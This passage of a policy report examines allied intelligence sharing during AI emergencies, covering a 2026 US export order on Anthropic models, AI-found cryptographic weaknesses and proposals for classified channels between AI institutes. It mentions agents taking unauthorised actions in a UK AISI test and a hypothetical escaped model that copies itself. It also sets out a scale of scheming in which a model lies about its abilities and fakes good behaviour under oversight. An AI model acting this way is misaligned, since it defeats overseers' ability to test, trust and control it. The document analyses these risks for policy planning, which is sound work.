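| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time; the company disables both models |
| 13 and 14 June | Anthropic sends technical staff to Washington; Britain reportedly asks for an exemption |
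| 15 June | Anthropic meets Commerce officials and the national cyber director |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the order |
| 23 June | A customer challenges the order in court |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Jassy warned that Amazon researchers had found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards that let them obtain information about cyberattacks the model was supposed to withhold. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. After the warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a day of tense calls with officials including the commerce and treasury secretaries. A White House official later described the export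 order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreign governments, as Axios reported that day, and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for Americans too. Even the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, was affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

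This was a kind of emergency analysis, since officials learned of a possible danger in a frontier model and judged it within about a day. They do not seem to have let the people who knew the model best check that judgement before acting on it. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. When the company examined what it believed to be the underlying report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software weaknesses, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness.

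Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But nearly 80 security executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter, writing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export bureau, defended the decision before Congress, saying that it rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. There is no public sign that anyone in Washington asked UK AISI, which had just helped to test those safeguards.

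Officials may have had other reasons. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the government acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was available. If so, the allies lost access as a side effect of a domestic decision, and good relations with Washington would have done little to prevent it.

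### Britain's request and the G7 summit

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to President Trump reportedly said there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that administration officials expected any relaxation to apply to all countries. Both articles take the "zero chance" remark from the Telegraph, so neither independently confirms it. The British government denied asking for an exemption, and Britain did not get one.

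The order was also a concern at the G7 summit in Évian, France, a few days later. The G7 consists of the United States and six of its closest allies, all of them NATO members except Japan. Some participants tried to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Chatham House warned that the scheme would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

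European leaders met Trump, Amodei and the heads of other AI companies at the summit. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" when essential services depend on one supplier. On 22 June, with the ban still in force, the Five Eyes cyber agencies published their advice that organisations should use AI to defend themselves.

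### American organisations first

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). About 100 organisations regained access, and Chatham House noted that all were American. Under those terms, a British engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 while the British government's testers still could not.

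Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Before the government withdrew the order, CAISI, a civilian institute, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers found them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Johnson, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*). The work took more than two weeks even though the developer cooperated fully, only one government was involved, and nobody had to trace an escaped model.

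Allied users did not regain all their earlier access as soon as the order was withdrawn. Fable 5 returned everywhere on 1 July, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when international partners could use Mythos 5. In August CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most advanced security models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

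After the June dispute, Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, help from its own technical staff, and quick warnings about serious flaws in its safeguards. These commitments would be useful in an emergency, but Anthropic made them to "designated government partners" in the United States, so allies would depend on the US government to share what it learned.

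### UK AISI during the ban, and again in September

Neither Anthropic nor the British government has published an account of UK AISI's access during the 18 days. The institute almost certainly lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the order covered foreign governments and Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model and no longer could, though he did not name the institute. UK AISI may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The order did not cover that model, and TNW reports that some early users still had it.

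The institute had Mythos 5 again by late July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 test runs in which the institute used the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, access that ordinary customers do not get. The June order thus interrupted the institute's work on the new models for between two and a half and about seven weeks.

A second interruption came on 1 September, when, according to the Financial Times, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had it. The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. The company gave no public explanation.

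Later that month it emerged that the White House's cyber office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request covered the models the two companies launched on 22 September. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with the fact that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier in September. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the companies had not followed it consistently.

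On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and writes that Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's instruction. If these reports are right, the restriction lasted about six weeks. Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or either company, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

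The September episode is in some ways more worrying for allies than the June order, because a request was apparently enough. The June order was a formal letter citing legal powers, which newspapers could publish and a customer could challenge in court. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thought any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than another two years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal is evidence against that prediction, since a British minister apparently got the decision changed. But it took weeks, and analysts in an emergency would need the model the same day.

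### Earlier halts in sharing intelligence

In February 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because the US government would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut off most of the military intelligence it supplied to New Zealand. New Zealand stayed in the signals intelligence partnership, and Australia, Britain and Canada kept sharing their own material with New Zealand, though they could not pass on American secrets. The United States restored cooperation in stages. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, the last intelligence restrictions ended in August 2009.

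The pause for Ukraine was much shorter. The United States stopped sharing intelligence in early March 2025, days after Trump and President Zelensky argued in the White House. The CIA's director confirmed the pause on 5 March, and it ended on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Reports differed on whether the Americans had stopped everything or kept sending some warnings of attacks. France said it was still supplying its own intelligence.

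During the same week, Washington suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that provided satellite images from Maxar, an American company. This is the earlier case most like the Mythos order, because Ukrainian analysts lost a commercial product that they could search themselves and use to check what others told them.

Allies have also held back intelligence from the United States. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more selective about what they shared with the Americans. They were worried about political misuse of intelligence and human rights, but said they still worked well with the CIA and the NSA. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped supplying information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because British officials considered American military strikes on such boats illegal.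 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to New Zealand, 1985 | Most American military intelligence | Signals intelligence partnership; other members' own material | About 24 years until full restoration |
| United States to Ukraine, 2025 | American intelligence; access to some satellite images | European intelligence; possibly some American warnings | About six days |
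| Netherlands to United States, 2025 | Some items, decided case by case | Routine cooperation with the CIA and NSA | No announced end |
| Britain to United States, 2025 (reported) | Information on suspected drug boats | Other intelligence sharing | No announced end |
| US order on Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models | 18 days, and longer for allied users of Mythos 5 |
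| US request to developers, September 2026 (reported) | Some British tests before release | UK AISI's other work with developers | About six weeks, if it began with Mythos 5.1 |

The Five Eyes cases are fairly reassuring about the partnership's core. Even during the partnership's longest quarrel, New Zealand remained a member and kept receiving material from three of its four partners. Intelligence agencies have many separate exchanges and can stop one without stopping the rest. A government can also keep using reports it has already received. However, a user who loses access to an AI model that runs on its developer's computers can't ask it any further questions.

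The British and Dutch cases raise a different problem, because both governments withheld information over what they thought the recipient might do with it. An ally that discovered a powerful new method of attack while studying an escaped model might hesitate to tell Washington for the same reason, particularly if it feared that the US military would use the method.

### Reports and models under different laws

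Originator control and clearances determine who may read an American intelligence report. A frontier model's developer decides who may use the model. The Commerce Department can override that decision under export law, and the events of September suggest that the White House can also influence it with a request.

The two sets of rules can give opposite results for the same person. Permanent residents of the United States may not read NOFORN reports, but the export rules don't define them as foreign persons, according to Harvard Law Review. A British engineer with permanent residence in California could therefore be exempt from the June ban but still barred from reading a NOFORN report about the model. Conversely, a cleared analyst at GCHQ might have been allowed to read an American report on Mythos 5 but not to use the model.

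Five Eyes connects its members well to the agencies that write reports, but much less well to the officials who control exports. British liaison officers work with the NSA, but the NSA did not issue the June order and was itself affected by it. An ally trying to get a model switched back on would have to persuade the Commerce Department, the White House and the developer.

A report is enough for some purposes, such as recognising the escaped model's traffic. But a second team needs the model, or a close copy, to repeat the test or try a question the first team did not think of. An ally with only the report would be in much the same position as the Americans who read Curveball's claims that Iraq had mobile weapons plants but could not question him.

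It is also uncertain whether American law treats use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a law that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

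The main difficulty is that a user who sends a question over the internet receives an answer, not the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export bureau took the position that remote use of software is not an export, provided no underlying technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as receiving it. The department could reply that a user who asks enough questions can train another model on the answers and so copy many of the original's abilities. But source code can also be reconstructed, with difficulty, from a finished program, and the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

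The customer that sued on 23 June, a company with employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court had much less reason to rule on the question. Congress was then considering a bill that would give the department explicit power over remote access, so a future order might have a stronger legal basis.

Handing over a model's weights is different, because whoever has them has the working model, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology. A developer that wanted British analysts to examine a dangerous model would therefore run less legal risk by letting them test it on the company's own computers than by sending them a copy, although the June order covered both.

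Export law could matter even after a model has escaped abroad. Dutch analysts would not need an American licence to examine the copy running in their own data centres, but they would want the developer's engineers to explain it. The law's definition of technology includes information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. If the Commerce Department had placed the escaped model under export controls, those engineers might need a licence to answer the Dutch analysts' questions.

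## The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in late 2026

In December 2026 the American and British governments confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government privately, and the US had told Britain through classified channels. The public learned that the weaknesses existed but not which algorithms they affected. The episode is the closest case so far to an AI emergency handled through intelligence channels. Because officials saw no immediate danger, it tested the channels' secrecy and expertise more than their speed.

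### From the companies to London

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have always existed, so the lasting fix is to replace the affected algorithms. The companies promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

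The dates in the table come mainly from *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) and a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October | Anthropic pauses cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to one unnamed source |
| November | Google largely stops its own research, also reportedly at the NSA's request |
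| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which is separate from the secret findings |
| 2 December | The NSA and other US agencies announce that companies have disclosed discoveries; eight technology companies support the call to upgrade |
| 3 December | Britain's cyber agency confirms the discovery |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say publicly that they found the weaknesses |
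| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on such research |

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

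The most useful dates for judging the channel are not public. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and Whitehouse did not say when the Americans told Britain. If the NSA asked Anthropic to pause in October because of these findings, it may have known about them for two months before Britain confirmed them. But the NSA could have been reacting to earlier work, and it could have told GCHQ the same day. The published UKUSA text covers intelligence from foreign communications, so it would not have required the NSA to pass on an American company's discovery.

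### What the governments disclosed

In a notice on 2 December, the NSA told those responsible for the most sensitive US government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), which is designed to resist attack by future quantum computers. The companies say these newer algorithms rest on different mathematical principles and do not share the newly found weaknesses. In a second statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

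Whitehouse added that the discovery affected algorithms already in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and told people not to worry about their bank accounts. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The companies also withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

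This was much like a tear line, in that officials told everyone what to do without saying how an attacker might proceed. It worked reasonably well because the remedy is largely the same whichever older algorithm is weak. By contrast, a cloud firm could do little with a warning about an escaped AI model if the warning did not describe the model's traffic.

The two messages, that the discovery was valid and that there was no immediate threat, can both be true because cryptographers call an algorithm broken well before anyone can break it in practice. For example, the best publicly known general attack on P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve method, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer. The table shows how long that attack and two hypothetical improvements would take on a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second.

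| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About two weeks |

An attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major discovery but no practical danger, while one needing 2⁸⁰ would be a disaster. An outside government cannot tell which it faces, or how close the next improvement might come to a practical attack, unless it knows which algorithm is affected and how large the improvement is.

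Outsiders soon began to guess what the secret discovery was. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had told operators, in published guidance, to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects these and other clues, none of which the governments have confirmed. If Valsorda's inference is correct, it suggests that when governments keep a weakness secret, advice specific enough to help defenders can also show attackers where to look.

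The timing of the announcements led many people to confuse Anthropic's published attack of 30 November, which concerned the newer standards, with the secret findings, which concerned older algorithms. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By 5 December an American official had told Axios that people did not have to hoard food. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices and called the upgrade a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

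### Who else knew

At least one private company was briefed. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older algorithms used to secure websites. His advice may have been a precaution, since Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, was not broken.

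The clearest public account of an ally learning the secret comes from Britain. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that on 3 December the office of the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed with the NSA that the advances could seriously threaten encryption, though not imminently. On 5 December the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its own guidance, *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026). The date alone does not show whether the Canadians had received a classified briefing or were responding to the American notice.

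Whitehouse's account covers only Britain and does not show whether the United States also briefed Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the EU or NATO. They could have been briefed without any public statement, since intelligence agencies rarely announce what they tell each other, and Britain might have said nothing if journalists had not asked.

The civilian AI institutes' part is equally uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote only that they had told "the US government". That could include CAISI, which has testing agreements with both companies, and UK AISI could have learned of the findings from the NCSC, but neither is confirmed. The civilian body with the most obvious public duty was NIST, which sets American civilian standards for cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026) reported that it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in the new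 standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian criticises NIST for naming no weak algorithms and apparently not addressing the private disclosures. He thinks NIST should speak publicly for the government on the subject, and that independent cryptographers should be briefed and allowed to talk.

### How well a small circle can check

Researchers can check a finding very differently when they may discuss it openly, as Anthropic's earlier discoveries show. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them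 without endangering anyone.

A cryptography blog post from the following day, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains why the HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES attack. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered secret keys and forged signatures. The AES attack saved effort in a subtler way, which is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof that the saving is real, but it still often takes a human expert to make sure that the theorem it proves is the one that matters.

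The secret findings could be of either kind. If the attack is still too slow to run in full, checking it means working through the mathematical argument, which GCHQ has the staff to do. Whitehouse did not say whether GCHQ had done so or had relied on the NSA's conclusion. An agency that repeats an ally's judgement adds little to it, as the Iraq case showed. The original findings are at least partly independent, because two rival companies separately found weaknesses, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

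Outside cryptographers openly assessed the attack of 30 November within days and concluded that it was interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Researchers in Tokyo or Paris could have objected if they had seen a mistake. But only people who know the details of the secret findings can object to them. According to Soghoian, outsiders who know those details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

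Still, the circle kept the working method from becoming public through 8 December, while at least two governments and several companies knew enough to recommend the same remedy. Publishing the attack for worldwide checking would have tested the result better, but it would also have given every hostile intelligence service the method years before many systems were ready.

### The countries that use the same algorithms

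The same cryptography protects banks in Nairobi, ministries in Seoul and hospitals in Berlin, so a weakness would cause harm far beyond the countries that know about it. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it once they can, and a government that upgrades its cryptography in 2030 cannot protect messages copied in 2026.

Even the governments and companies closest to the discovery are working to very different deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to upgrade their own systems in several years' time, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should change by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. He said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. *Fears over AI’s threat to encryption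 spark a race* (Balakrishnan, McIntyre and Reevely, 2026) reports that Canada was planning to move high-priority government traffic by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

An official whose country has not been briefed has to decide which of these dates to follow. It is alarming that the companies are hurrying, because they know the details. Britain also knows something of the discovery and has kept its dates, which is some reassurance, but a government has far more old equipment to replace than an AI developer does, so the British may have judged that they could not go faster. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade can take important systems offline, and that it would lack the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer changes. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*, also from that week, gives advice that does not rely on any single date. It advises organisations to use the upgrade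 to make sure they can change their cryptography again, because the field is developing faster than they are used to.

Foreign governments also have a reason to distrust the NSA. It protects American communications and breaks into other people's, so a secret weakness in a common algorithm could be valuable to it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information could answer. Its decision to warn the public counts in its favour, but its secrecy about the details leaves the German and South Korean governments relying on an agency that may be able to use those details against them.

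### Whether to pause the research

The NSA appears to have wanted control over future discoveries as well as existing ones. Faisal, summarising the New York Times, writes that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Reuters' sources said the NSA was also considering whether to claim the right to see significant findings first and to require people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

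On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing reports of a pause. Several accounts citing unnamed sources support those reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then said publicly that decisions about such work should be the government's. He called code-breaking "a huge national security issue". *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the arrangement as something like "a secret regulatory regime".

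The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, argued in Fortune on 4 December for disclosing such discoveries carefully without slowing legitimate research. She reasoned that nobody can assume they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If adversaries can find the same weaknesses, a pause in California mainly reduces the time defenders have to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement and added that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

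Others made similar objections. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the view that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The American government had already tried in the 1990s to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, and eventually failed.

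There is still a case for a short pause despite these objections. If American models are some months ahead, stopping work on a particular attack could give banks and governments those months to upgrade. The benefit shrinks as rivals catch up, and a few months is little time compared with an upgrade that lasts until 2035. Allies would find a clearance requirement harder to justify. The United States rarely clears foreigners, so the requirement would exclude many of the cryptographers best able to find mistakes, including people from Five Eyes countries.

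### Why this finding suited signals agencies

The NSA and GCHQ were built to make and break codes. Soghoian notes that the NSA describes itself as the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. So when a company brought the NSA an attack on an encryption method, the agency already had staff with security clearances who could judge whether the attack worked, how much it would cost to run and who might be able to afford it.

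A second team could also check the finding without access to the model that produced it, its weights or the developer's logs. All the team needs is a written description of the mathematical attack, which a classified report can contain. The British could therefore examine the discovery even if the United States had cut off their access to American models, as it did in June.

A failure of AI behaviour would be quite different. Suppose the concern is that a model copies itself or deceives its testers. A mathematical attack that is correct stays correct whoever checks it, but a model may misbehave only occasionally. In UK AISI's incident in July, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, and if each run is independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

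1 − (112/122)ⁿ

A second team that ran the test once would probably miss the behaviour, and would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Unlike the British checking a mathematical attack, the team could not work from a report alone. Experience in testing models would matter much more than experience in breaking codes.

| Kind of emergency | What analysts must examine | Who is probably best placed |
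|---|---|---|
| A mathematical attack on encryption | A proof or a program | Signals agencies and academic cryptographers |
| A workable nuclear weapon design | The design | Nuclear weapons laboratories |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Malware and network records | National cyber centres and security companies |
| A model that copies itself or deceives testers | Its behaviour over many runs, and the developer's records | AI institutes and the developer |

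In the last case, signals agencies could still look for the model's traffic abroad or learn whether a foreign state had obtained a copy. The NSA also has its own centre for AI security. A real emergency may not fit one row of the table. If an escaped model used a new attack on encryption to get into hospital systems, GCHQ's mathematicians could assess the attack, but they would need UK AISI and the developer to work out what the model was likely to do next.

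## Proposals for joining civilian and classified channels

If an emergency requires both GCHQ's mathematicians and UK AISI's model testers, a channel that includes only one group will lack expertise on part of the problem. Several proposals would bring them together, most directly by letting some staff at the civilian institutes handle classified information. The legal tools for this exist, but governments wrote them for other purposes, and they do not cover every pair of countries in the institute network.

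### Classified warnings between institutes

Pistillo and Stix made the most detailed proposal in 2024. They worried that governments often learn what a model can do only when its developer releases it. They proposed dividing each dangerous ability into earlier, weaker ones, called precursory capabilities, and arranging these in zones leading up to a red line. A red line is a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

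An illustrative scale covers scheming, in which a model pursues goals covertly. In the earliest zone, the model can reason that others may affect or oversee it. Later it can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if anyone discovers them. Closer to the red line it can lie about its abilities and fake good behaviour in tests, and at the far end it can do this under strong oversight without anyone noticing. Developers and institutes would have to agree on the real scales.

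Under Pistillo and Stix's proposal, a developer would tell an AI institute about each precursor to a red line as soon as internal tests revealed it. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model moved towards the red line, if necessary by classifying it or putting it in a special access programme, which restricts access further than classification alone. It would then alert the other institutes that could protect the information equally well. American intelligence reports already carry markings such as "REL TO NATO" (releasable to NATO), and Pistillo and Stix imagine a "REL TO AISI" marking for cleared institute staff who need to know. Selected employees of the developers would also get clearances.

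This would save time in an emergency, because analysts in several countries would already know which models were close to a red line and whom to call about them. It also goes much further than Thurnherr's scheme, which would keep most pre-release results from the network. In a small precedent, UK AISI used a 2024 memorandum between the two governments to give its American counterpart the results of its tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

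Pistillo and Stix prefer the institutes to other recipients because the institutes don't compete with developers and mostly don't regulate them. For the EU's AI Office, which does regulate developers, Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall around the testing staff or legal protection for companies that report in good faith. EU law already gives this protection to those who report suspected money laundering.

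One difficulty is that the American executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A government report on a model would qualify, but the developer's own test logs might not while the company holds them. Another is that information about more dangerous models gets more protection, so the fewest people can read about a model when it is closest to causing harm. In an emergency, more people suddenly need to know, so the institutes would need a quick way to move information to less protected levels.

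### A shared project, a national laboratory and a public register

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) goes further and considers a joint project to train the largest frontier models, with companies, the United States and its allies sharing the cost. Belfield suggests that the likely members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies such as France or the Netherlands.

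Belfield ranks this allied project against a purely private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security, because more partners mean more chances for spies, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's contribution to a debate. Belfield doesn't weight the seven qualities, so someone who thinks feasibility matters most could prefer one of the other two projects.

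The attraction for emergency analysis is that allied scientists would have worked on the model before it went wrong, and its records would belong to a project their governments helped fund. But Belfield expects the computers to be in the United States under American security, with the US government consulting allies but making the final decisions. The allies' main protection would be their right to complain or leave. That protection looks weak after the export order of June 2026, since an ally that left in protest during an emergency would have even less access than before. Belfield also warns that secrecy can prevent people from checking facts, and says it helped cause the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap" panics.

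Britain announced a smaller project, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, at a NATO cyber conference in London on 25 November 2024. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) lists GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence laboratory Dstl, the AI institute and two universities among its partners. The government wanted the laboratory to work with other countries, starting with Five Eyes and NATO members. The laboratory reported an initial budget of £8.2 million (LASR, 2024).

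Its public work since then has been mostly commercial. Its first programme, in 2025, helped small British companies develop AI security products. The American company Cisco became its first technology partner that year, and the two have since invited small British firms to work on securing the AI supply chain. The laboratory also held a discussion in San Francisco with GCHQ's director and guests from the British and American technology industries. *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential of AI* (2025), published by Plexal, which manages the laboratory's work with industry, focuses on investment and increasing demand for secure AI.

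The laboratory has announced no joint programme with a Five Eyes or NATO government and no role in emergencies, though it may do classified work it does not advertise. It is still useful as a national model. The AI Security Institute lists the laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and Dstl among its partners, so British civilian and security staff have a reason to know each other before a crisis. The same day it announced the laboratory, the government also announced a £1 million project to help allies respond to cyber incidents, which was closer to emergency work than the laboratory.

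In October 2026, 420 scientists proposed a system that relies on openness instead of clearances. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) calls for an international body to record every case in which an AI model escapes its containment. Developers and testers would have to report these incidents to the body, which would eventually make them public. The delay would allow a combined system, in which cleared analysts see a report at once and everyone else sees it after the danger has passed. The signatories did not specify how long the wait should be or who would decide. They also wanted developers to keep models with strong hacking skills off the internet by default, which would prevent some emergencies.

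### What agreements on secrets allow

Pistillo and Stix would use security-of-information agreements that already exist, so it matters which secrets those agreements cover and which countries have them.

The UK Government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) describes two kinds of agreement for exchanging classified information internationally. General security agreements are treaties that cover all departments and their contractors. Defence arrangements cover only defence secrets and are often memoranda of understanding, which are less formal than treaties. To send a Secret report to Japan's institute, UK AISI would need a good reason, a recipient who needs to know, the originator's consent, and confidence that Japan could and would protect the report.

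Matching two countries' classification levels can be awkward. Under the British-Japanese agreement, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, Japan treats a UK Secret report as *gokuhi*. UK Restricted has no Japanese equivalent, so Japan normally protects it one level higher, as *hi*. Japanese *hi* material corresponds to UK Confidential, which Britain no longer uses, so British officials generally treat it as Secret. Under the British guide, they should avoid requiring foreign partners to hold a Secret clearance to read the partners' own Confidential material.

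The Restricted level may be the most useful for AI institutes. Under the British rules, people need a clearance only for foreign information at Confidential or above, and Restricted material has no compulsory nationality limits. Pistillo and Stix believe that UK AISI probably marks what developers tell it as "official-sensitive-commercial", which is roughly the British equivalent of Restricted. If the developer consented, UK AISI could therefore share much of this information with a partner institute without waiting months for people to be vetted. Staff would still need approved encryption and could not discuss the information on an ordinary phone line.

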